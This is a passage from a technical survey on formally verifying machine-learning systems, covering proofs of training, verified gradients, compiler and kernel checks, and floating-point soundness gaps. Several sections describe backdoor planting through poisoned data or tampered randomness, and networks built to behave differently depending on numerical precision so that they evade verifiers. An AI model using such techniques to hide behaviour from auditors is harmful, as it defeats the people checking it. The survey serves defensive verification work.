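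The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. Choi and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 and on Pythia language models with up to a billion parameters. They say that the protocol is not provably robust, and that it will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. This is a serious weakness for detecting backdoors, since 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The auditor also has to see the seller's data and weights.

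Zero-knowledge proofs can remove both the gap and the need for access. The seller first publishes cryptographic commitments, which fix the data and the weights without revealing them. It then translates every forward pass, backward pass and weight update into equations and proves that the committed values satisfy them. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or repeating the run, and a false claim passes only with negligible probability.

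Proving how a model was trained takes an enormous amount of computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that early practical protocols handled little more than logistic regression. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reached an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. A later system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers. At that rate, a thousand steps would take more than ten days, and large models train for far more steps than that.

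*zkLLMPoT* handles models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving how well a finished model does on a test, rather than how it was trained. The seller commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, so the seller can't tailor the model to them. The seller then proves the model's score. Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for the largest, counting only the main operations. A model can still score well and have a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test.

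Even a complete proof of training would miss the random-feature backdoors of 2022 unless it also covered the random numbers, because the seller runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers, that the seller prove they were sampled correctly, or that several servers generate them jointly.

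A proof of training establishes only which data and procedure the seller used. If the data contained poisoned examples, a seller who trains on it honestly produces a backdoored model and a valid proof. A zero-knowledge proof makes the poisoning harder to notice because the buyer never sees the data. The seller could address part of the problem by proving that training followed a method with its own poisoning certificate, such as taking a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. The buyer could then rely on that certificate without having watched the training, but would still have to assume that the number of poisoned examples was within the poisoning budget.

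## What can be proved about the code that trains and runs a model?

Certificates for inputs and training data apply to a real system only if its code computes the functions the certificates describe. When it doesn't, the system may still seem to work, because a bug in a learned model often causes only a few more mistakes, and nobody knows in advance how many the model should make. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, point out that a wrong gradient can make training stall, but so can noisy data, an unsuitable model or numerical instability. Developers tend to suspect those causes first, so a bug can remain indefinitely.

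A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this happens. It computes

y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂

y₂ = 3x₁ + 4x₂

Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit that either output rises. Raising x₁ by a small amount t raises the loss by t + 3t = 4t, and raising x₂ by t raises it by 2t + 4t = 6t. The backward pass, which is the part of the training code that computes gradients, should therefore return (4, 6). A programmer who mixes up the rows and columns of the weights gets (1 + 2, 3 + 4) = (3, 7) instead. The program runs without an error because the result has the right shape. Since (3, 7) points within 11 degrees of (4, 6), a training step that uses it still lowers the loss, but less efficiently.

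### Three bugs in a production system

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse for some users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

- Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to the way the company spread traffic across servers.
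- A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai characters in the answer.
- XLA, the compiler that translates the model's code for TPUs, mishandled an operation called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable next tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results.

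Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

A proof could most plausibly have excluded the top-k bug, because the requirement that the result always include the most probable token is short and exact. But the proof would have had to cover the compiled code for that chip, since the same program gave correct results on ordinary processors. A proof over the real numbers would also have missed a related problem that Anthropic found in December 2024, because rounding caused it. Some parts of the program calculated with 16 bits and others with 32, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was the most probable, and that token disappeared.

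The other two bugs are harder to match to a theorem that would have ruled them out. One could prove that a router sends every short request to the right kind of server, but someone would have to write down that requirement and prove it again whenever the routing code changed. A proof about the token probabilities would have helped only if it covered the settings that engineers deployed.

### Gradients

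The layer above also gives a small specification that one can prove by hand. Let f be a layer, and let Df(x) be its derivative at x, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. The backward pass receives a list g of the rates at which the loss changes with each output. It is correct if

∀x, ∀g: backward(x, g) = Df(x)ᵀ g

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the table. For a layer f(x) = Wx + b, the proof is as follows:

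1. Output i is Wᵢ₁x₁ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ, so it changes with xⱼ at the rate Wᵢⱼ. The derivative is therefore W itself.
2. Entry j of Wᵀg is W₁ⱼg₁ + … + Wₘⱼgₘ.
3. The code for the backward pass computes exactly this sum for each j.

With the weights above and g = (1, 1), the sums are 4 and 6. Proving the faulty program correct would require showing that Wg = Wᵀg for every g, which is false for these weights, so the proof fails at the line with the bug.

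The theorem for ReLU needs the extra assumption that no xᵢ is zero, because ReLU has no derivative at zero. ReLU's backward pass keeps gᵢ where xᵢ is positive and replaces it with zero elsewhere, which matches the derivative for positive and negative inputs.

The chain rule gives the derivative of a whole network as the product of its layers' derivatives. Transposing that product reverses the order of the layers, so the backward pass runs from the last layer to the first. One proof for each type of layer, plus one proof that layers combine correctly, therefore covers every network built from those types of layers.

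Selsam and colleagues gave the first machine-checked proof of this kind in 2017, for Certigrad, a system they wrote in an early version of Lean. Their theorem also covers networks that draw random numbers as they run. The gradient of such a network varies from run to run, and they proved that its average equals the gradient of the average loss.

Writing the proof exposed two mistakes in the faster version of their code, and it also showed that their specification lacked some necessary conditions. A failed proof can even reveal the right answer. In one of their examples, a program is supposed to return the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) but returns 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim that the program is correct to

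1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false, and the right-hand side is what the program should have returned.

Certigrad trained a small image model on MNIST as well as the widely used library TensorFlow did, and took only 7% longer per pass over the data. It was this fast because it used Eigen, an ordinary C++ library, for the matrix arithmetic. The theorem assumes that Eigen is correct and that rounding causes no problems.

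*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader system built in the current version of Lean, with an interface like that of PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library. It includes a proof of the formula above for any network made of operations that each have their own derivative proof. It also makes the dimensions of every table of numbers part of that table's type, so Lean can reject a program that combines tables of incompatible shapes before the program runs.

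On a graphics processor, however, TorchLean uses PyTorch's C++ library to do the arithmetic and compute the gradient of each operation, according to the project's documentation, LeanDojo's *TorchLean*. The Lean code determines which steps the backward pass takes, so the proofs cover how the program combines the steps but not the computation within each one.

In *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, Koonce extends the proof closer to the hardware. He represents each training step as a data structure in Lean, proves that the structure computes the correct derivative, and prints it in a format that a compiler accepts. He does not prove that the printed text has the same meaning as the data structure, that the compiler translates it correctly, or that rounded arithmetic stays close to exact arithmetic. He tests these assumptions by running the same step through two independent compilers. On a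 small MNIST network, the losses after the first step agreed to about two parts in ten million.

This approach works for networks of practical size. According to *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, the project's page on the Lean package index Reservoir, a ResNet-34 with verified gradients reached 74.14% accuracy on ImageNet and a ConvNeXt-T reached 82.15%. Each result was within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy of the same network trained with unverified code.

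### Compiler rewrites

Before a network runs, a compiler replaces parts of the calculation with faster equivalents. The XLA compiler has hundreds of rewrite rules for doing this, and until recently developers relied on unit tests to check them. A project page on Reservoir cites a 2024 study that found 84 bugs in production compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. Developers confirmed 49 of the bugs.

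A rule has to work for tables with any number of dimensions, and one that works for lists can fail for grids. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two procedures as an example. Along each dimension, one keeps the first half of the entries and the other keeps every second entry. Both then set to zero every entry that is past the first position in all dimensions.

For the list (a, b, c, d), the two procedures give (a, b) and (a, c) before the last step, but both give (a, 0) after it. For a 4 × 4 grid, they give different results, because the last step clears only the bottom right corner of the remaining 2 × 2 grid. The top right corner still holds the second entry of the first row under the first procedure and the third entry under the second. A compiler that swapped these procedures would therefore pass every test on lists.

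TensorRight proves that both sides of a rule are equal for every number of dimensions and every size, as long as the rule's stated conditions hold. Arora and colleagues showed that they can calculate a bound on the number of dimensions for each rule, and that a rule that holds up to its bound also holds above it. An automatic solver then checks the finitely many cases up to the bound, with the sizes left as unknowns. For 110 rules, the solver had to check only one case.

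TensorRight proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA, 108 of them in under a second each. The best earlier automatic tool could prove 16. Most of the remaining rules use operations that TensorRight's language lacks, such as rearranging a table's entries into a different shape.

Proofs can also help compilers produce faster code. The XLA compiler has a rule that merges padding (adding a border around an image) into the convolution that follows, but only in simple cases. Its developers wrote in a source code comment that for the harder cases "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved that a version of the rule covering those cases is correct.

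These theorems are about the rules, not the C++ code that applies them. Someone has to translate each rule into TensorRight's language, and if they correct a mistake without flagging it, the mistake stays in the C++ code. TensorRight also doesn't check how XLA turns an operation into instructions for a particular chip, which is where Anthropic's top-k bug occurred.

### Distributed training plans

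Large models train on thousands of processors, so software has to divide every calculation among them. In the layer from the beginning of this section, one processor might hold the weights of y₁ and another those of y₂. In the backward pass they compute (1, 2) and (3, 4), which they have to add to get (4, 6). If the code skips the addition, each processor continues with only its own part. Both parts point in roughly the right direction, so the loss may still fall.

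In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) found 25 to 28 bugs in how each of three widely used training systems divides work among processors. Tests often miss these bugs because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so engineers expect small differences between runs and may mistake a bug for noise. Engineers also can't compare a full-scale run with the same run on one processor, because the model is too large.

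TrainVerify compares the divided calculation, called the execution plan, with the model as its developers would write it for a single processor. For every table of numbers t in the single-processor version and every input x, it proves that

t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x)

where t₁ to tₙ are the corresponding parts on the different processors. The symbol ⊕ stands for adding the parts, joining them end to end or, if they are copies, checking that they are identical. The proof covers a complete training step, including the backward pass and the weight update.

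Lu and colleagues make this feasible for very large models by splitting the calculation into short stages that they prove separately, and by shrinking the matrices. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different numbers, so a proof for small matrices extends to large ones, as long as the small ones keep at least two entries in every dimension that matters.

| Model | Processors in the plan | Time to verify |
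|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9 hours |

A nine-hour check on one machine takes little compute compared with weeks of training on thousands of processors. But the plans came from nnScaler, a Microsoft research system, so the results don't cover the runs in which Meta and DeepSeek trained the original models.

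Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler. In one, the system split a long text among several processors, and each processor treated its piece as the beginning of the text.

TrainVerify treats the single-processor model as correct by definition. Its proofs also depend on the correctness of the code that runs on each processor, the library that moves data between processors, and about 40 operations that the team rewrote by hand for the solver. The proofs use exact numbers and do not cover errors in memory management.

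A similar problem arises when a company runs one model on several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of a model written in different frameworks. Several earlier tools apply known equalities until the two calculations match. The paper's tool works the same way, but it discovers the equalities it needs as it runs.

### GPU kernels

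None of the proofs above cover the kernels, the small programs that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run at the same time. A kernel can be wrong in the same ways as other code, but it can also have a data race. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a shared total of 10. If both read the total before either writes, both write 11, and the total ends up as 11 instead of 12. The result depends on timing, so a test may pass a thousand times before it fails.

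Researchers have had tools to prove that a kernel has no races for over a decade. *Racer* (2026), which introduces a new checker, notes that the tools' results hold only for the hardware behaviour and within the limits that each tool supports. A kernel without races can still compute the wrong function, so recent work also tries to prove that a fast kernel gives the same result as a simple reference program.

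*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) introduces one such tool, Dirigo, and compares it with three others. CUDA, in the table below, is Nvidia's language for writing kernels.

| Tool | What it does | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | a solver compares two kernels | the reference must also be in CUDA, and kernels that merge several operations are excluded |
| ProofWright | a language model writes the proof that links a kernel to PyTorch code | only some kernels from the easiest level of a standard benchmark |
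| Kuiper | a programmer writes the kernel in a language with built-in proofs | so far, kernels from the same easy level |
| Dirigo | compares existing CUDA code directly with PyTorch code | the kernel's steps and memory addresses may not depend on the data |

Dirigo's restriction suits matrix multiplication, where the program performs the same steps whatever the numbers are. It excludes looking up a word in a table, because the address depends on the word, and it probably excludes many ways of finding the top k tokens. The fastest kernels raise further difficulties because they often give groups of threads different jobs, such as fetching data and doing arithmetic, and the groups have to wait for each other at the right moments. *SentryWard* (2026) attempts to verify kernels of this type.

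Kernels do nearly all the arithmetic but have the weakest proofs. Their functional proofs mostly cover simple operations, while theorems about gradients cover whole networks and those about training plans extend to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Memory safety

Some bugs let an attacker take over the machine instead of just making the model worse. A model loader, for example, reads numbers from a file that a stranger may have written. Suppose the file specifies a table of 65,536 × 65,536 one-byte entries, and the loader stores the product as an unsigned 32-bit integer. The product is 2³², one more than the largest value that fits, so the computer stores 0. The loader then reserves no memory and writes the table over whatever data comes next in memory, which may let the attacker run code.

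The specification is that the loader never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved, whatever file it is given. Stating this requires no mathematics about learning. A proof covers the 65,536 case even if nobody has thought of it. Published proofs for the loaders of common model formats are hard to find, but writing them now takes much less effort than it used to.

Memory safety alone would not make every model file safe to open. Files in Python's pickle format, which people have long used to save models, can include instructions to run any program. A loader can follow those instructions without any memory errors and still give an attacker control of the computer. The loader's specification therefore also has to forbid running code from the file.

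### The change in cost

Until recently, only a few programs justified the effort of a full proof. The best-known is seL4, a small operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. Its proof has 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler itself.

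Language models now do much of this work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when the coding tool Claude Code completed many difficult proof steps on its own but needed an expert to manage the project. By October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to patch them before the proof could succeed.

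The proofs for these 123 libraries are limited. For one RISC-V library, the theorem is that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The theorem does not cover programs that use the library in other ways, and the library could still return wrong answers without crashing. The seL4 proof gives a stronger guarantee, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the 123 libraries and seL4's 20 person-years are not directly comparable.

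Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification in translating material from Rocq, another proof system, into Lean. One rule, that each translation must keep its original meaning, served as the specification for every piece. Most software has no such rule, so someone has to decide separately what each part should do.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because the proof checker rejects any false step and the model can try again. He would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. The argument is convincing for the proof itself, but the checker does not test whether the theorem is the one that users need. So if a model writes the specification as well as the code, a person still has to read the specification.

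### When the specification is wrong or too weak

A specification can be true by definition and so put no constraint on the code. For example, one ReLU theorem in Koonce's library defines the backward pass as the transposed derivative and then states that the two are equal. Koonce therefore also proves that the rule in the code, which keeps the gradient where the input is positive, equals the derivative for inputs other than zero. TorchLean avoids this problem by rejecting any derivative certificate that only states that the backward pass equals itself.

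A false assumption is worse, because anything follows from it. Selsam and colleagues give the example of assuming that x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0. It leads to

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

and from 0 = 1 one can prove that any program is correct. They left out some technical conditions on purpose in their first draft, to save time, and added them later. Their code turned out not to need any changes, but until then the proof offered no strict guarantee.

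The most dangerous mistakes may be in the model's definition. A language model learns to predict the next word, so its training code has to hide the words that come later. George and colleagues describe a bug that leaks some of that hidden information to the model. The gradient theorem still holds for the faulty model because the backward pass is the exact derivative of the wrong calculation. TrainVerify would accept a plan that reproduces the leak on 8,192 processors. To rule out the leak, someone has to specify separately that if two texts agree up to a given word, the model's outputs up to that word must agree too.

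Even with the right specification, correct code still trains a poisoned model from poisoned data. Correct gradients are also as useful to an attacker as to a developer. The backward pass that returned (4, 6) shows which small change to the input raises the loss fastest, and many test-time attacks start from this calculation.

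## Does a proof about the mathematical network hold for the network that runs?

Most proofs about neural networks, including those that use bound propagation and those that verify gradients over the reals, assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. The rounding errors are usually far too small to change a label, but a proof that ignores them applies to a slightly different function from the one that runs. An attacker can look for inputs to which the two functions assign different labels.

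### Why the order of additions matters

Most machine-learning libraries store numbers in single precision by default, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, fits exactly. Just above that, only the even ones do. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 therefore lies halfway between two numbers that the computer can store, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, the computer gets

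2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers, and the exact answer is 1.

Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can fall in single precision. At x = 15 the computer returns 0.9375, but at x = 15.0000029 it returns about 0.9374999.

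A network adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each unit. A graphics processor splits such a sum among many threads and then combines their partial sums, so the order of additions depends on how it divides the work. On a server for language models, the order can also depend on other people's requests. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the server adds and removes requests between steps, which changes the shape of the batch and can change the order of additions. The values computed for the same token can then differ in their final digits.

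Libraries also switch between algorithms. Winograd convolution, for example, rearranges the calculation to run faster but has larger rounding errors.

### Counterexamples to verified robustness

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) were the first to show systematically that these differences can defeat a verifier. They trained small image classifiers to be robust on MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, and on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, then checked them with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer programming verifier that is complete in theory.

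For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had certified and dimmed each one until the certificate barely held. The smallest margin near such an image is so close to zero that rounding can change its sign. They then searched around the worst permitted change for an image that the running network misclassified.

The searches for counterexamples covered five implementations of convolution in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 had a counterexample, 66 of them on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution accounted for 32 of the 82. Some of the other searches failed only because the verifier ran out of time, so more counterexamples may exist.

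CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds were loose enough to leave room for rounding errors. But this protection was accidental, and Jia and Rinard got false proofs from CROWN too when they designed the network themselves.

Jia and Rinard warn that claiming a slightly smaller radius than the one verified, such as 0.09999 instead of 0.1, still guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the rounding errors are smaller than the gap. Someone who designs the network can make the errors much larger.

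### Soundness in theory and in deployment

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if everything it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if everything it proves is true of the network as deployed, with the precision and order of operations of the real environment. That environment may vary from run to run.

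Interval analysis, the standard way to achieve theoretical soundness, provably does not give practical soundness. The sum 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 shows why. A careful interval verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it adds the numbers in that order, nothing needs rounding and it returns the interval [1, 1]. This is correct for the exact sum, but a machine that computes 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32-bit floating point returns 0.

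If the verifier follows the machine's order, it first bounds 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, then subtracts 2²⁴ to get [0, 2], which contains the machine's answer. A verifier working in 64 bits would return [1, 1] in either order, so here extra precision makes the bound wrong for the deployed network.

Szász and colleagues also argue that practical soundness takes much more computation. Checking every order of addition separately is impractical, since there are over 34 million ways to add just ten numbers two at a time.

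To test existing verifiers, researchers built networks that detect features of the environment they run in, such as the numerical precision or the order of additions, and behave differently in response. The environment acts as a backdoor's trigger, so the attacker does not have to alter any input. On MNIST, one network classified 98.11% of images correctly in one precision and 0.11% in another. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the errors in the second precision were systematic. None of the verifiers they tested covered every environment. A buyer who tests and verifies such a network in one environment might therefore notice nothing until it runs in another.

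This problem affects honestly trained networks much less. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a certifier that has a machine-checked proof and calculates in exact fractions. It certifies an input if the margin is larger than the radius times a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change. On three ordinary networks, a search among images with standard 8-bit pixels found no false certificate at the usual radii. Counterexamples existed only for changes of about two millionths or less.

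Murray then altered the networks by adding a large constant in one layer and cancelling it in the next. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certifier's results stay the same. On a real machine it leaves large rounding errors, for the same reason that the 1 was lost when added to 2²⁴. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

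### Following the machine's order

One response is to fix the order of operations and have the verifier follow it. For language models, engineers have written batch-invariant kernels, which return the same result for a token whatever else is in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) measured 527 trillion operations per second for an ordinary matrix multiplication and 194 trillion for the batch-invariant version. It also found that ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second, but when an eleventh request needed a repeatable result, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to about 415. *CoRun* argues that full batch invariance is stronger than necessary and gets repeatable results by padding and scheduling the batches instead.

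Even when a machine's results are repeatable, a proof about them must be based on the calculation the machine performs. Verifiers usually read a network in an exchange format called ONNX, which Manino and colleagues say leaves out too many implementation details. George and colleagues add that a network's meaning can change each time a tool converts it, from PyTorch to an export format, then to ONNX and finally to the verifier's own format. TorchLean avoids this by running and verifying the same representation.

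One can also skip the exchange format and verify the C code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks, ranging from single functions such as SoftSign to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh barely helped.

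Even a successful proof of this kind would apply to only one implementation. A new graphics processor or a library update could change the order of additions, in which case the user would have to verify the network again. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of verifiers that account for rounding to state which implementations the results cover.

### Fixed-point arithmetic

The order of addition doesn't affect the result if the network uses whole numbers, as long as no sum grows too large to store. In integer arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in any order. Fixed-point arithmetic extends this to fractions by storing every number as a whole multiple of a small step.

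Jia and Rinard describe a version that tolerates floating-point hardware. If all weights and unit outputs are multiples of 0.1, their products and sums of those products are multiples of 0.01. Rounding to the nearest hundredth then recovers the exact answer, as long as the total rounding error is below 0.005.

Quantising a network, which means converting its numbers to coarser ones, produces a new function that needs its own proof. Suppose a network returns the first label when the margin 0.54x₁ − 0.46x₂ is positive. At the input (0.9, 1) the margin is 0.026. Rounding both weights to the nearest tenth gives 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is −0.05 at the same input, so the label changes. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate the quantised network's integer arithmetic into a mixed-integer program bit for bit, so that the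 proof covers the calculation the processor performs.

The opposite approach is to make the hardware match the mathematics. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) explores chips that compute with real numbers, so that a proof over the reals would apply directly. The work is at an early stage.

### Adding a proved error margin

Murray keeps ordinary floating-point arithmetic and proves a limit on how far rounding can move the network's scores. For a sum of n products, the error is at most about

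((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values)

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the numbers 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ this gives roughly 3 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 6. The true error was 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so the limit is loose, but it holds for every order of addition. It therefore avoids the need to check the orders one by one.

The certifier carries this limit forward through the network. At each layer it takes the largest error the previous layer could have passed on, multiplies it by the most that the layer can magnify a change, and adds the layer's own rounding. It also proves that no number becomes too large to store. An input x then gets a certificate for radius ε if, for every other label,

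m − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0

Here m is the margin that the machine computes at x, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin. E₀ bounds the effect of rounding at x, and E₁ bounds it at every other input within ε. The proof needs both because L applies only to the exact margin, and rounding can make the computed scores jump between two inputs, however close they are. The proof therefore has to relate the computed margin at x to the exact margin there, then to the exact margin at the other input, and finally to the computed margin at that input. If m is 1, L is 2 and ε is 0.3, then m − Lε is 0.4, and the certificate still holds if E₀ + E₁ is below 0.4.

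Murray tightens the margin before deployment by running the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, measuring how far the single-precision values differ, and replacing part of the worst-case limit with that measurement. The proof still covers every input within ε.

The table gives the certified accuracy of each network. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and HIGGS contains measurements from simulated particle collisions.

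| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | With error margin | With margin and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

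Five of the six networks lose less than four percentage points of certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network loses over half its certified accuracy, although the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. The difference comes mainly from the inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its overall size is large compared with the radius. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, while the certifier's allowance for a drop in the margin grows with the radius.

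Certification takes between 2 and 17 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per network. The certifier certifies nothing at the usual radii on any of the altered networks, which is the correct result. The certifier covers only fully connected networks with ReLU units.

Earlier tools that account for rounding lose more certified accuracy by doing so. ERAN, which uses linear bounds, adds an allowance for rounding to each product, and these allowances build up quickly. Murray tested a version deliberately made too lenient about rounding. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy still fell from 41.26% to 3.00% in single precision, even though it had to cover a smaller set of changes. On MNIST, it fell only from 97.09% to 96.73%.

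Mixed-integer programming can also be made sound for floating-point networks. Shifu Yang and colleagues did this in 2024 with FMIPVerify, which uses ranges of real numbers that contain the rounded results. According to Murray, they tested it only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of his, the smallest of which has 216,000 parameters.

### The competition's rule for counterexamples

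The organisers of the annual verification competition need to decide whether a submitted counterexample is real, and rounding makes this harder. Until 2026 they accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which relaxed the property being checked. Ladner and colleagues point out that one tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample that existed only under the relaxed limits, and both could count as correct.

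Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, on an ordinary processor, and check the outputs. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is confirmed and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If they fall short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool is penalised.

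Suppose a counterexample needs a margin of zero or less. One tool proves that the margin is always positive. Another calculates −0.00001 for some permitted input, and the organisers' run gives 0.00005 for the same input. Both tools get their ten points despite their contradictory answers, so a borderline counterexample no longer overrules a proof.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Their reference run also rounds, so a different machine could classify the closest cases differently. The rule also doesn't extend the proofs to real machines. Murray lists the winner, α,β-CROWN, among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, so certified accuracies such as the 66.04% on CIFAR-10 apply to the mathematical networks. His searches suggest that few of those certificates would fail for an honestly trained network in single precision, but they are tests and don't prove it.

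### Fewer bits and flipped bits

Single precision is generous by current standards. Chips for machine learning often work with 16 bits or even 8, and the gap between the model and the machine grows as the number of bits falls. For the three honestly trained image networks, Murray measured how large a change the counterexamples needed in each format:

| Format | Radii of the counterexamples found |
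|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The largest 16-bit radius is equivalent to changing one pixel by about two brightness steps out of 255, which is no longer negligible. The error margin also grows. In 64 bits it doesn't prevent any certifications, but in 16 bits neither Murray's certifier nor ERAN could certify any input. Many chips add 16-bit products in 32 bits, which reduces the error, and Murray suggests modelling this next.

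Software can also depart from the standard rules of rounding. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small numbers with zero in single precision and offers no supported way to turn this off. He extended his theory to cover this behavior, though without a machine-checked proof.

Hardware faults break another assumption, that the weights don't change after the verifier reads them. An attacker or a random fault can flip a bit in memory. In single precision, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit integer, one flip changes the weight by at most 128 quantisation steps, which is one reason quantised networks tend to withstand such attacks better than floating-point ones.

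*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) introduces BFAVerifier, which the paper describes as the first framework to prove that a quantised network resists bit-flip attacks. It combines approximate bounds with mixed-integer programming, and either proves that no permitted flip causes the harmful behaviour or lists every vulnerable weight.

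## What if the verifier itself is wrong?

A bug in a verifier can cause it to certify a property that is false. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every task in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. No other tool found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

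### Exploitable flaws in a certifier

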